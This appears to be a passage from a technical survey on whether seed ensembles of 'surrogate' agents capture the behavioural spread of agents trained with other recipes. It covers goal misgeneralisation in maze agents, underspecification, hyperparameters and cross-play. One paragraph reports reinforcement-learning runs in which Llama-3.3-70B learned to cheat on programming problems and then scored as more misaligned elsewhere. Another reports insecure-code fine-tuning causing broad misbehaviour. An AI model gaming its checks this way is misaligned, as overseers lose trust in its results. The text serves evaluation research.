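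The theory also leaves out much of what happens in reinforcement learning. It covers infinitely wide networks that don't learn new internal features and whose training data are fixed in advance. In reinforcement learning, an agent's early behaviour affects which situations it later trains on, so small differences between seeds could have effects that its formulas don't capture.

### Procedural variance, data variance and bias

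Statisticians have a more general way to describe what seeds leave out, which also applies to networks of ordinary size. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide a model's expected error into noise in the data, bias and variance. Bias is the gap between the average model and the truth. They then split the variance of a prediction ŷ in two:

Var(ŷ) = E_D[Var_γ(ŷ)] + Var_D(E_γ[ŷ])

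Here D is the training dataset and γ is the random choices made during training. The first term is procedural variance, which measures how much models differ when they train on the same data with different seeds. The second is data variance, which measures how much the average model would change with a different sample of training data. The data are part of the recipe, so data variance is the recipe variance of a set of recipes that differ only in their training sample.

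The members of a seed ensemble all train on the same dataset, so the ensemble estimates only procedural variance. To see how much this omits, Jiménez and colleagues generated data from a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where they added almost no noise, and is smooth on the right, where they added a lot. They drew 20 datasets, trained ten networks on each, and compared the variance among these 200 networks with the variance within an ordinary ensemble of ten. The ordinary ensemble captured the procedural variance but underestimated the total.

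The ensemble also gave misleading results on the left of the curve. Regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting overly complex functions, kept all ten networks from learning the rapid oscillations. They made similar mistakes there, so their disagreement was low. Each network also estimated the noise in the data from the size of its errors, so its noise estimate included its own bias. Jiménez and colleagues found the same problems on a real dataset and recommend treating such uncertainty estimates as lower bounds.

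Adding seeds doesn't solve this. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, used a similar division and calculated the variance of an ensemble's average prediction. With m members it is

data variance + procedural variance / m

As m grows, the average converges, but only to the average for one dataset. Huang and colleagues considered bias from the choice of model usually negligible for large networks, because they can represent almost any function. Jiménez and colleagues accept that large networks can represent the right function but argue that regularisation and limited data can still prevent them from learning it.

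Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach a more favourable conclusion about seed ensembles. They simulated new datasets by giving random weights to the existing training examples, and trained several seeds on each reweighted dataset. They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, split the total into a part due to seeds and a part due to reweighting, and estimated the ratio between them by fitting a line across test examples:

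| Task | Reweighting part relative to seed part | Ordinary ensemble relative to seed part |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 |

By these ratios, seeds account for roughly 65 to 83 per cent of the total, and an ordinary ensemble captures most of that share. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture the larger source of uncertainty.

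The two groups agree about what an ensemble measures and differ mainly in what they count as the total. Jain and Bates leave out bias by assuming that some setting of the network's weights gives the true probabilities and that training would reach it with enough data. They acknowledge that this can be unrealistic for neural networks. Their reweighting also represents only new samples of the same kind of data, so it provides no evidence about changes to the architecture, the learning rate or the kinds of levels in the curriculum. A tester therefore can't use the 65 to 83 per cent as the share of behavioural spread that seeds would cover.

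Bias matters differently for surrogates than for ordinary predictions. If the surrogates and the agent under test all fail at the same maze in the same way, the shared mistake helps the tester predict the agent. Bias is a problem when the agent's recipe leads to a different mistake or to none.

### Error that seeds share in language models

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much of a model's error shows up as disagreement between seeds. A language model's loss is lower when it gives more probability to the text that actually follows. Even a perfect predictor would have some loss, because text is partly unpredictable. If E is this irreducible loss, L̄ is the average loss of the ensemble's members and L_pool is the loss of their combined prediction, then

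L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E)

The left side is the average member's avoidable error. The first bracket is the visible part of that error, which disappears when the members' predictions are combined. The second bracket is the invisible part, which remains in the combined prediction.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues combine predictions by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities and rescaling the results to sum to one. The visible part then equals the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to each member's, so it directly measures disagreement and can be calculated without knowing the right answer.

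For example, eight Pythia models with 405 million parameters had an average loss of 0.588 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per byte of text. Their combined prediction had a loss of 0.562, so the visible part was 0.026. If the irreducible loss is 0.334, the invisible part was 0.228, almost nine times as large. Correcting for the small number of seeds raises the visible part to 0.030, or 11.7 per cent of the avoidable error.

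Both parts shrink as models grow, roughly in proportion to N^(−γ) for the visible part and N^(−α) for the invisible part, where N is the number of parameters. The table gives these exponents for four sets of open models with different seeds:

| Models | γ (visible) | α (invisible) | Visible share in smallest models | Visible share in largest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.200 | 0.285 | 8.1% (14 million) | 11.7% (405 million) |
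| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 0.240 | 5.3% (7 million) | 11.8% (1.3 billion) |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 0.256 | 9.5% (191 million) | 11.6% (1.3 billion) |
| Delphi | 0.200 | 0.326 | 9.3% (447 million) | 14.4% (9.7 billion) |

The Delphi exponents imply that making a model ten times as large multiplies the visible part by about 0.63 and the invisible part by about 0.47. The visible share of the error therefore grows even though the disagreement shrinks. Some exponents are sensitive to which models the fit includes. Including the two smallest sizes, for example, lowers the Pythia exponent from 0.200 to 0.138.

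The growth of the visible share also depends on E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated it at 0.317 nats per byte, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper limit is the lowest loss that any model they tested achieved on the same text. Their published losses show how much the choice matters for Delphi:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
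|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The visible share grows with model size across the plausible range of E. It would fall only if E were below about 0.14 to 0.20, depending on the family, as it would be if text were perfectly predictable. The rate of growth is much less certain. The projected share for a Delphi model with a trillion parameters ranges from 11 to 25 per cent.

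Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require estimating E, using a stronger model's predictions in place of the truth. The visible share again grew with size in every family they tested, though its level depended on which stronger model they chose.

The members of each of these seed ensembles share most of their avoidable error. Some of it comes from the limited size of the models and some from their shared data and training method. An agent from another recipe may share this error too, so its size is not an estimate of recipe variance. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, which come from the same developer but differ in training data and procedure. The fitted disagreement for these pairs at a billion parameters was 0.029 nats per byte, only a little above the 0.021 to 0.027 for the four sets of seed ensembles. This comparison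 mixes model families, so it cannot isolate the effect of the recipe. The earlier comparison of Pythia sizes found larger differences between recipes than between seeds.

Training ensemble members to disagree more did not make up for what they share. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a reward for disagreement during training, the visible disagreement grew at every model size, but mostly because the individual models got worse. Sharing early training reduced disagreement, and the later the members branched from a common model, the larger the reduction.

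## When the seed alone decides which goal is pursued

Models trained with the same recipe but different seeds can pursue different goals when training leaves the goal ambiguous. This is the strongest argument for seed ensembles, and the clearest evidence for it comes from agents in mazes.

### A yellow gem or a red line

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in randomly generated mazes. They then put it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the colour and the shape of its old target. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time in a sample of 102, leaving out cases where the red line blocked the way. Agents trained with other seeds behaved similarly, which suggested that such agents learn colour and not shape.

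Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek examined this result in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* and noticed that the choice had not been fair. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and new objects in pure colours. Training one agent in this version took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours.

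They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and tested every agent on the same 1,000 new levels. Each test level held a yellow gem and a line of another colour. An agent's preference for an object was the share of levels on which it reached that object first. They also counted steps to check whether each agent could still navigate. Trained agents needed about 4 steps on average, while an agent moving at random needed 96.

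An agent heading for one object sometimes runs into the other by accident. To find out how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference.

| Line in the test, next to a yellow gem | Behaviour of the 100 agents |
|---|---|
| Red | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
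| Green | Many preferred the line, and others preferred the gem |
| Blue | Some could no longer navigate well |

The same 100 agents behave nearly uniformly in the first row but are divided in the second. A tester who used only the red line would have concluded that the seed hardly matters. Behavioural spread therefore depends on the test situation as well as the set of agents.

### Learning through one colour channel

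The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in two of the three grids. On a black background, the objects appear as follows:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | visible | visible | – |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible | – |
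| Red line | visible | – | – |
| Green line | – | visible | – |
| Blue line | – | – | visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through either the red or the green channel, and the reward is the same both ways. Given a choice between a green line and a yellow gem, an agent that relies on the red channel detects only the gem and goes to it. An agent that relies on the green channel goes to the line, because in that channel it looks exactly like the yellow line from training. An apparent preference for colour or shape would then come from an arbitrary choice of channel.

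By this reasoning, a red line should divide the agents too, with the roles of the two channels swapped. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the background textures had prevented this, because their colours are unevenly distributed among the channels. They trained 100 new agents with black backgrounds, and the results for red and green lines became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both channels.

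They then checked whether one preference predicted another. An agent that picks a green line over a red one presumably relies on the green channel, so it should also pick a yellow gem over a red line. A linear regression across the 100 agents gave an R² of 0.56, so the first preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in the second.

The colour channel an agent learned to detect does not fully explain which goal it pursues. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible in only one channel, so they all had to use the same channel. Yet when given a choice between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this split. A tester should not expect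 to predict from the inputs alone how the seeds will divide.

The study's seeds determined the training levels as well as the initial weights, so an ensemble whose members all trained on the same levels might have been less divided. The network design and learning algorithm stayed fixed, so the study cannot show how agents from other recipes would divide. Replacing the textures with black did change the recipe and seems to have shifted the split, but the test mazes changed in the same way, so the shift may not come from the training.

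Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained 108 maze agents with the same algorithm to reach objects such as red crosses and black diamonds. In mazes with unfamiliar pairs of objects, the shape of the training goal generally influenced the agents' choices more than its colour did. The objects and mazes differed between the two studies, and Brown and Young used one seed for each training history, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of the difference. The results do suggest that a preference for colour in one recipe's seed ensemble may not carry over to another recipe.

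### Rare behaviours and the number of seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also looked for unusual agents. They trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. The line is visible in all three colour channels, so there are more ways to learn the task. Each agent was then tested on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 levels for each pair.

Some behaviours appeared in only one agent. Agent 439 was the only one that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Agent 2875 did worse than an agent moving at random when both objects were lines in a single primary colour. With so many measurements, some oddities will be noise. One agent appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but these preferences were so weak that Ramanauskas and Şimşek attributed them to chance.

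If a share p of all agents from a recipe behaves in a certain way, the probability of seeing at least one such agent in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p):

| Share of agents with the behaviour | Probability of seeing it in ten runs | Runs needed to see it with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.9% | 5 |
| 1 in 5 | 89% | 14 |
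| 1 in 10 | 65% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 2% | 1,497 |

A handful of seeds is enough to reveal an even split, such as the one between red and green lines, but detecting a behaviour that occurs in one agent in 500 takes about 1,500 runs. For a single candidate goal, those runs would take 1,000 hours of computing in the simplified maze and 60,000 hours in the original one. The true rate of such a behaviour is also very uncertain, since one case among 512 agents gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90.

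A tester doesn't need to have seen every behaviour, as long as the calculation allows for unseen ones. If none of ten surrogates with goal A shows a behaviour, up to 26 per cent of such agents could still show it, by the same formula. Suppose the agent under test shows this behaviour, as does every agent with goal B. A tester who had set its probability under A to zero would rule out A, whereas one who had set it to 26 per cent would multiply the odds of B by less than four.

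### Underspecification

This problem is an instance of underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Such models may behave very differently on other data.

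They distinguish this from a flaw in the training data that misleads every model. For example, a program for diagnosing skin cancer came to rely on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis, so any accurate model trained on those pictures would tend to use them, and retraining with a new seed would not help. In an underspecified problem, by contrast, several solutions fit the data equally well, and two runs of the same procedure can end up with different ones.

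D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They retrained the models while varying arbitrary details such as the seed, then ran stress tests to measure behaviour that ordinary accuracy tests miss. In every application, models with about the same accuracy on ordinary data differed on the stress tests. They say the choice of weight initialisation method or step-size schedule could also have this effect.

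### Language models that split between two rules

Recent experiments show that changing only the random seed can sharply change how a model behaves. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, for example "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" A model can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary verb. Both rules gave the right answer on every training question, but the test used sentences on which they differ. On this test, a model scores 100 per cent if it follows the main-clause rule and 0 if it follows the first-auxiliary rule.

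Zhao and colleagues trained models from 80 seeds in each setting. When 90 per cent of the sentences in the training text favoured the main-clause rule, most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, so an average would describe almost none of them. Three-layer models trained on the same text formed a single group at around 70 per cent, so the change in architecture from three layers to six split one group of scores into two.

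In experiments on the same task, *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that runs with some seeds committed to one rule while runs with other seeds kept switching between the two, although training loss was stable and similar for all of them. The behaviour of a run that keeps switching depends on when training stops.

The share of seeds that learns each rule can also depend heavily on the recipe. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers to tell whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. A shortcut was to check only the largest number, and they varied how often this gave the right answer in training. The table shows how many of 30 seeds at some point scored 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut fails:

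| Training examples on which the shortcut works | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 13 |
| 90% | 0 | 23 |

In the bottom row, a seed ensemble of the smaller model would suggest that no agent learns the true rule, but the larger model learns it in about three-quarters of runs. The shortcut fails on some training examples, so training is not strictly ambiguous, yet whether the larger model learns the true rule still depends on the seed.

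Some training recipes appear to rule out a behaviour whatever the seed. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to recognise balanced strings of brackets, with 15 runs for each of 18 recipes. The training data fitted both a rule that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and a stricter rule that the brackets are also properly nested. All 270 models were at least 99 per cent accurate on strings like those in training. On strings where the rules give different answers, models with two or three layers could follow either one, depending on their settings and seed. None of the one-layer models learned the nesting rule. Depth and weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, most influenced which rule a model learned.

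There is less evidence from large language models, because few researchers can afford many runs. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure computer code, which can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Two models showed this effect with both seeds tried, and three with only one. Two seeds give little information about spread, and a cut-off for statistical significance can exaggerate the difference between them. For example, one of the three models had effects of 1.34 and 2.29 points on a ten-point scale, and only the second counted as significant.

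In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning on programming problems that it could pass by cheating. Some runs never learned to cheat, and these did not become more misaligned in other situations. The ordinary runs that did learn to cheat had misalignment scores from 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny also started from a version of the model that had first been trained on documents presenting such cheating as acceptable. Its cheating runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, so this one change to the training history moved every cheating run above the range of the ordinary seeds.

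## Hyperparameters and implementation details

A hyperparameter can shift the typical behaviour of agents trained with a recipe, which adds to the recipe variance. It can also change how much behaviour varies between seeds, in which case a seed variance measured with one recipe is wrong for another.

### A near reward or a far one

The discount factor, γ, is a clear example of the first effect. It is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much an agent values later rewards. A reward r that arrives after k steps is worth γ^k × r to the agent now. Developers usually set γ close to 1. For example, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, used 0.99 for two cooperative games and 0.999 for a third.

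Suppose a maze has a small gem worth 5 points, 10 steps away, and a large gem worth 10 points, 100 steps away in the other direction. The agent can take only one.

| Discount factor | Value of the small gem, 5 × γ¹⁰ | Value of the large gem, 10 × γ¹⁰⁰ | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4.52 | 3.66 | Small gem |
| 0.999 | 4.95 | 9.05 | Large gem |

The large gem is worth twice as much, so the agent should go for it whenever γ^d is more than one half, where d is the number of extra steps needed to reach it. This holds for up to 68 extra steps with γ = 0.99 and up to 692 with γ = 0.999.

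Suppose a test has 200 levels, with extra distances of 1 to 200 steps. An agent that has learned its task perfectly takes the large gem on 34 per cent of levels if γ is 0.99 and on every level if γ is 0.999. Changing the seed would not alter either figure, so the seed variance is zero. If half of all developers use each value, the standard deviation between recipes is 0.33. Real agents make mistakes and would switch less sharply as the distance grows, but the two averages would still differ widely.

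This could lead a tester to infer the wrong goal. An agent that wants any gem, whatever its value, always takes the nearer one. In the maze above, an agent that wants points and has a discount factor of 0.99 does the same. If all the tester's surrogates had a discount factor of 0.999, choosing the small gem would look like conclusive evidence that the agent doesn't care about points. The tester can avoid the problem by placing both gems at the same distance, because the discount then reduces both values by the same factor.

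### How much of the starting point survives training

A hyperparameter could change the scatter between seeds by changing how much the initial weights matter at the end of training. Das and colleagues varied the typical size of these weights and tested which settings reduce its effect. They used 25 sizes with ten seeds each on CIFAR-10, and subtracted the lowest average test accuracy from the highest.

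The earlier figure of 26.5 points came from plain gradient descent at a low learning rate. Accuracy fell from 85.0 per cent for the smallest initial weights to 58.6 per cent for the largest, even though all these networks fitted more than 99.5 per cent of the training images. Longer training did not help, but other changes to the recipe did:

| Recipe for a ResNet-9, with batches of 128 images | Gap in test accuracy, in percentage points |
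|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001, 300 passes through the data | 26.5 |
| Learning rate 0.001, 5,000 passes | about 26 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01 and a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| Well-tuned standard recipe | 0.0 |

Das and colleagues explain this with a tiny network that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. When training moves in very small steps, the product ab approaches the right answer but a² − b² keeps its initial value. A penalty on large weights makes this difference shrink exponentially. How far it shrinks depends on the strength of the penalty multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In the ResNet-9, the gap was still 17.4 points when this quantity was 0.94, but below one point when it reached 4.7.

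The study is only indirect evidence about seeds, because a new seed changes the initial weights but not their typical size. A recipe that removes the effect of size may still leave differences between seeds. Jordan's networks were about as accurate as those from the well-tuned recipe, and two of them with different seeds still disagreed on about 5 per cent of test images.

### Ensembles that vary the hyperparameters

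Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, combined both sources of variation. They pictured models in a grid, with hyperparameters along the horizontal axis and initial weights along the vertical. An ordinary seed ensemble is a column of this grid. A row contains models with the same initial weights and different hyperparameters. Their method, the hyper-deep ensemble, can choose members from a whole block:

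1. Train many networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
2. Select K of them by a greedy procedure. At each step, add whichever network most improves the ensemble's combined score on held-out validation data. The same network can be added more than once, which gives it more weight.
3. Train each selected setting with K different seeds.
4. Apply the greedy procedure again to the resulting block, and keep K members.

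With 50 initial settings and K = 5, the first selection reduces the number of training runs from 250, which is what five seeds of every setting would need, to about 70.

The table compares hyper-deep ensembles with seed ensembles that used the best single setting from the same search. Diversity is the disagreement rate divided by the error rate, the measure that Fort and colleagues used.

| Network, data and number of members | Accuracy, seeds only | Accuracy, hyper-deep | Diversity, seeds only | Diversity, hyper-deep |
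|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, 4 | 72.6% | 74.2% | 1.177 | 1.323 |
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, 4 | 93.7% | 94.0% | 1.393 | 1.451 |
| LeNet on CIFAR-100, 3 | 42.1% | 45.2% | 0.688 | 0.896 |
| LeNet on Fashion-MNIST, 3 | 92.0% | 92.6% | 0.475 | 0.594 |

Diversity rose by 4 to 30 per cent, so varying hyperparameters produced differences that seeds alone had not. Some of the increase may come from dividing by the error rate, which is smaller for more accurate ensembles. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-20 ensemble's error rate fell by 6 per cent, which could account for about half of the 12 per cent rise.

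These figures do not measure recipe variance, because Wenzel and colleagues selected the ensembles for accuracy, not to represent the ways an unknown model might have been trained. The greedy procedure favours networks that correct each other's mistakes, which tends to increase diversity, but it also rejects poor settings that a real developer might have used. The search was also narrow. It kept the architecture fixed, and for the ResNets it varied only label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions, and the strength of the penalty on large weights, which was set separately for six parts of the network.

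The extra diversity did not always help on unfamiliar inputs. Wenzel and colleagues used the confidence of ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 to detect images from other datasets. At a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, the hyper-deep ensemble wrongly accepted 23.7 per cent of house-number photographs, compared with 18.5 per cent for the seed ensemble. The hyper-deep ensemble did slightly better on CIFAR-100 images, wrongly accepting 46.9 per cent compared with the seed ensemble's 48.2 per cent.

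They also trained 70 networks, each with different hyperparameters, and applied the greedy procedure once. The resulting ensembles were nearly as good as hyper-deep ensembles built from the same number of runs. Giving every run its own hyperparameters therefore lowered accuracy only slightly, which is useful to a tester with limited computing power. A tester who wants to separate seed variance from recipe variance still needs to repeat settings with different seeds.

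### Cross-play

Cooperative games offer another way to compare separately trained agents. In self-play, agents that trained together play as a team. In cross-play, a term from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, each team contains agents from separate training runs. If run 1 produced players 1a and 1b, run 2 produced players 2a and 2b, and J is a team's average score, then

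cross-play score = ½ [J(1a, 2b) + J(2a, 1b)]

A simple game from Forkel and colleagues shows why this can differ from self-play. Two players each choose one of three moves at the same time, and both receive the score in the table:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Play 1** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Play 2** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Play 3** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains together can earn 2 points if both players always play 1 or both always play 2. Nothing in the game favours either convention, so the seed determines which one a pair learns. Every pair scores 2 in self-play, but two players with different conventions score −2 together. If seeds split evenly between the conventions, the average cross-play score is close to 0.

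Cross-play measures scores, not behaviour, but the two are closely related. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) trained ten seeds with each of three algorithms to play Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. They paired all 30 agents and recorded how often an agent's new partner chose the move its training partner would have chosen. This rate of agreement correlated with the cross-play score at 0.87 to 0.91, depending on the algorithm.

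### Other-Play in 22 implementations

Researchers in this field have a problem much like the tester's: they want agents that can cooperate with agents built by other people, but they usually test them only with agents trained from other seeds of their own code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) checked whether this is an adequate substitute.

They studied Other-Play, the training method that Hu and colleagues introduced to prevent arbitrary conventions. It uses a game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling its states and moves that leave the game unchanged. During training, each agent plays with partners whose labels have been shuffled. In the three-move game, shuffling swaps moves 1 and 2 half the time, so a pair that always plays 1 averages 0 points. Always playing 3 earns 1 point whatever the labels, so agents learn to do that instead.

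Wolski and colleagues applied Other-Play to the cooperative card game Yokai, using a standard learning algorithm called independent PPO. They started with three architectures and two entropy coefficients, which control how strongly training rewards random moves. They then created more implementations by changing details that independent programmers might choose differently:

- the discount factor and the λ coefficient, which affects how the learner estimates the value of a move
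- whether the learning rate falls during training
- limits on the size of updates
- the method for drawing initial weights
- the number of hidden layers
- the number of batches into which the learner divides its data

This gave 22 implementations. They trained eight seeds of each, or 176 policies in all, and a single seed took up to nine hours on a graphics processor. Eleven implementations had an average self-play score below 5, and Wolski and colleagues discarded them as incompetent. They then paired policies from the remaining eleven:

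| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds of the same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Partners from another implementation did almost exactly as well as partners from the same one, even though the study changed many implementation details. Wolski and colleagues conclude that testing with seeds is a reasonable proxy for testing with separate implementations. This is direct evidence in favour of seed ensembles.

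If the two averages are independent, the gap of 0.04 between them has a confidence interval from about −0.25 to 0.33, so changing the implementation could still lower the score by up to 7 per cent. The averages are also close only among implementations that learned to play. Half of the implementations did not, so these details clearly changed how agents behaved. Whether a tester should discard incompetent surrogates is a separate question.

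The choice of algorithm limits the result more. Other-Play is designed to remove arbitrary conventions, but arbitrary choices are a large part of what a tester needs to predict. Developers normally train an agent on its reward alone, without shuffled labels, and a surrogate for such an agent should be trained the same way. Wolski and colleagues say their findings may not extend to other games, learning algorithms or methods of coordination. One team wrote all 22 versions, so they probably vary less than code from independent groups would.

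An average score can also hide differences in behaviour. Two agents may earn the same number of points while playing differently, for example by collecting gems in a different order. In *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022), agents trained from different seeds of one architecture fell into clusters. They coordinated nearly perfectly within a cluster but scored close to zero across clusters, so hardly any pair scored near the average. Wolski and colleagues also saw several distinct groups of scores in Yokai, and trained eight seeds per implementation partly for that reason.

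### Hyperparameters that decide whether seeds agree

Without Other-Play, a single hyperparameter can decide whether seeds are compatible. Forkel and colleagues trained ordinary independent PPO agents to play Hanabi with two entropy coefficients. After training, the agents always played the move to which they gave the highest probability. Each row of the table comes from four seeds:

| Number of players | Entropy coefficient | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
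|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 24.76 | 3.57 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 24.59 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 24.34 | 24.10 |

Self-play scores are nearly the same across coefficients, so a tester could not tell from them which one a developer had used. Agents trained from different seeds develop incompatible conventions at 0.01, but at 0.05 almost any of them can replace another. A tester whose surrogates used 0.05 would conclude that nearly all competent agents with this goal play alike, and would be badly wrong if the agent under test had been trained with 0.01.

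Forkel and colleagues also prove that a high enough entropy coefficient can reduce seed variance to zero. In any cooperative game of this kind, there is a threshold above which training leads to the same policy from every starting point. That policy treats symmetrical options alike, so it has no arbitrary conventions. The proof assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps and that the policy is a table with a separate entry for every situation, so it doesn't strictly cover neural networks.

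The λ coefficient has both of the effects described at the start of this section. It controls how far the learner relies on the rewards that followed a move and how far on its own prediction of future reward. With two players and an entropy coefficient of 0.05, Forkel and colleagues found:

| λ | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.8 | 24.51 | 16.18 |
| 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
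| 1.0 | 14.96 | 14.96 |

Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed self-play performance but made the seeds compatible. Raising it to 1.0 kept them compatible but made them all play worse, a shift in typical behaviour. With a low λ, training relies heavily on the learner's predictions, and Forkel and colleagues suggest that errors in these predictions push different seeds towards different conventions.

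Four seeds give only a rough estimate of such scatter. Forkel and colleagues report a second set of two-player agents with an entropy coefficient of 0.01 and apparently the same settings as in the first table. The second set's cross-play score was 22.78, compared with 15.45 in the first table.

Changing a hyperparameter does not always change behaviour. Agents trained with different entropy coefficients cooperated almost perfectly when both coefficients were high and close together. In Yokai, however, agents from ordinary seeds became compatible only when the coefficient was too high for them to learn the game properly.

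Wolski and colleagues varied both coefficients and still found no gap between implementations. This may be because Other-Play removes many of the conventions that divided Forkel and colleagues' seeds, but the two studies' main results come from different games, so comparing them cannot confirm this explanation.

### Partners from other algorithms

A tester may not even know which learning algorithm a developer used. Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms and had each pair play 2,500 games. Five of the algorithms illustrate the range of results:

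| Algorithm | Self-play | Partners from the same algorithm | Partners from other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| SAD with an auxiliary task and Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| Independent Q-learning | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Value decomposition networks | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |

During training, the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) gives agents extra information about their partners' moves. Off-Belief Learning trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed random player had made them, so separate runs arrive at the same policy.

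Off-Belief Learning is the clearest counterexample to using seeds as a proxy for wider behavioural spread. Agents trained with different seeds work together as well as copies of one agent, so a seed ensemble would suggest almost no spread. Yet other agents with the same objective and equally good self-play scores play so differently that mixed teams score only 5.2.

Agents trained with value decomposition networks or SAD did slightly better with partners from other algorithms than with partners from their own. Agents from each of these two algorithms already vary so much that changing the partner's algorithm adds no further incompatibility on average. Across all nine algorithms, cross-play scores within an algorithm were a poor guide to scores with other algorithms (correlation 0.24).

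Some agents trained with the same algorithm differed in architecture as well as seed, so the third column does not always isolate the effect of the seed. The last column depends on which algorithms Lucas and Allen included, and most of their agents were based on value decomposition networks.

Lucas and Allen's own method, Any-Play, widens the range of behaviour during training. One agent learns to play in several distinguishable styles, and its partner learns to recognise and cooperate with all of them. Adding Any-Play to SAD with the auxiliary task raised the score when paired with other algorithms from 13.1 to 14.2, but lowered the self-play score from 24.1 to 22.5.

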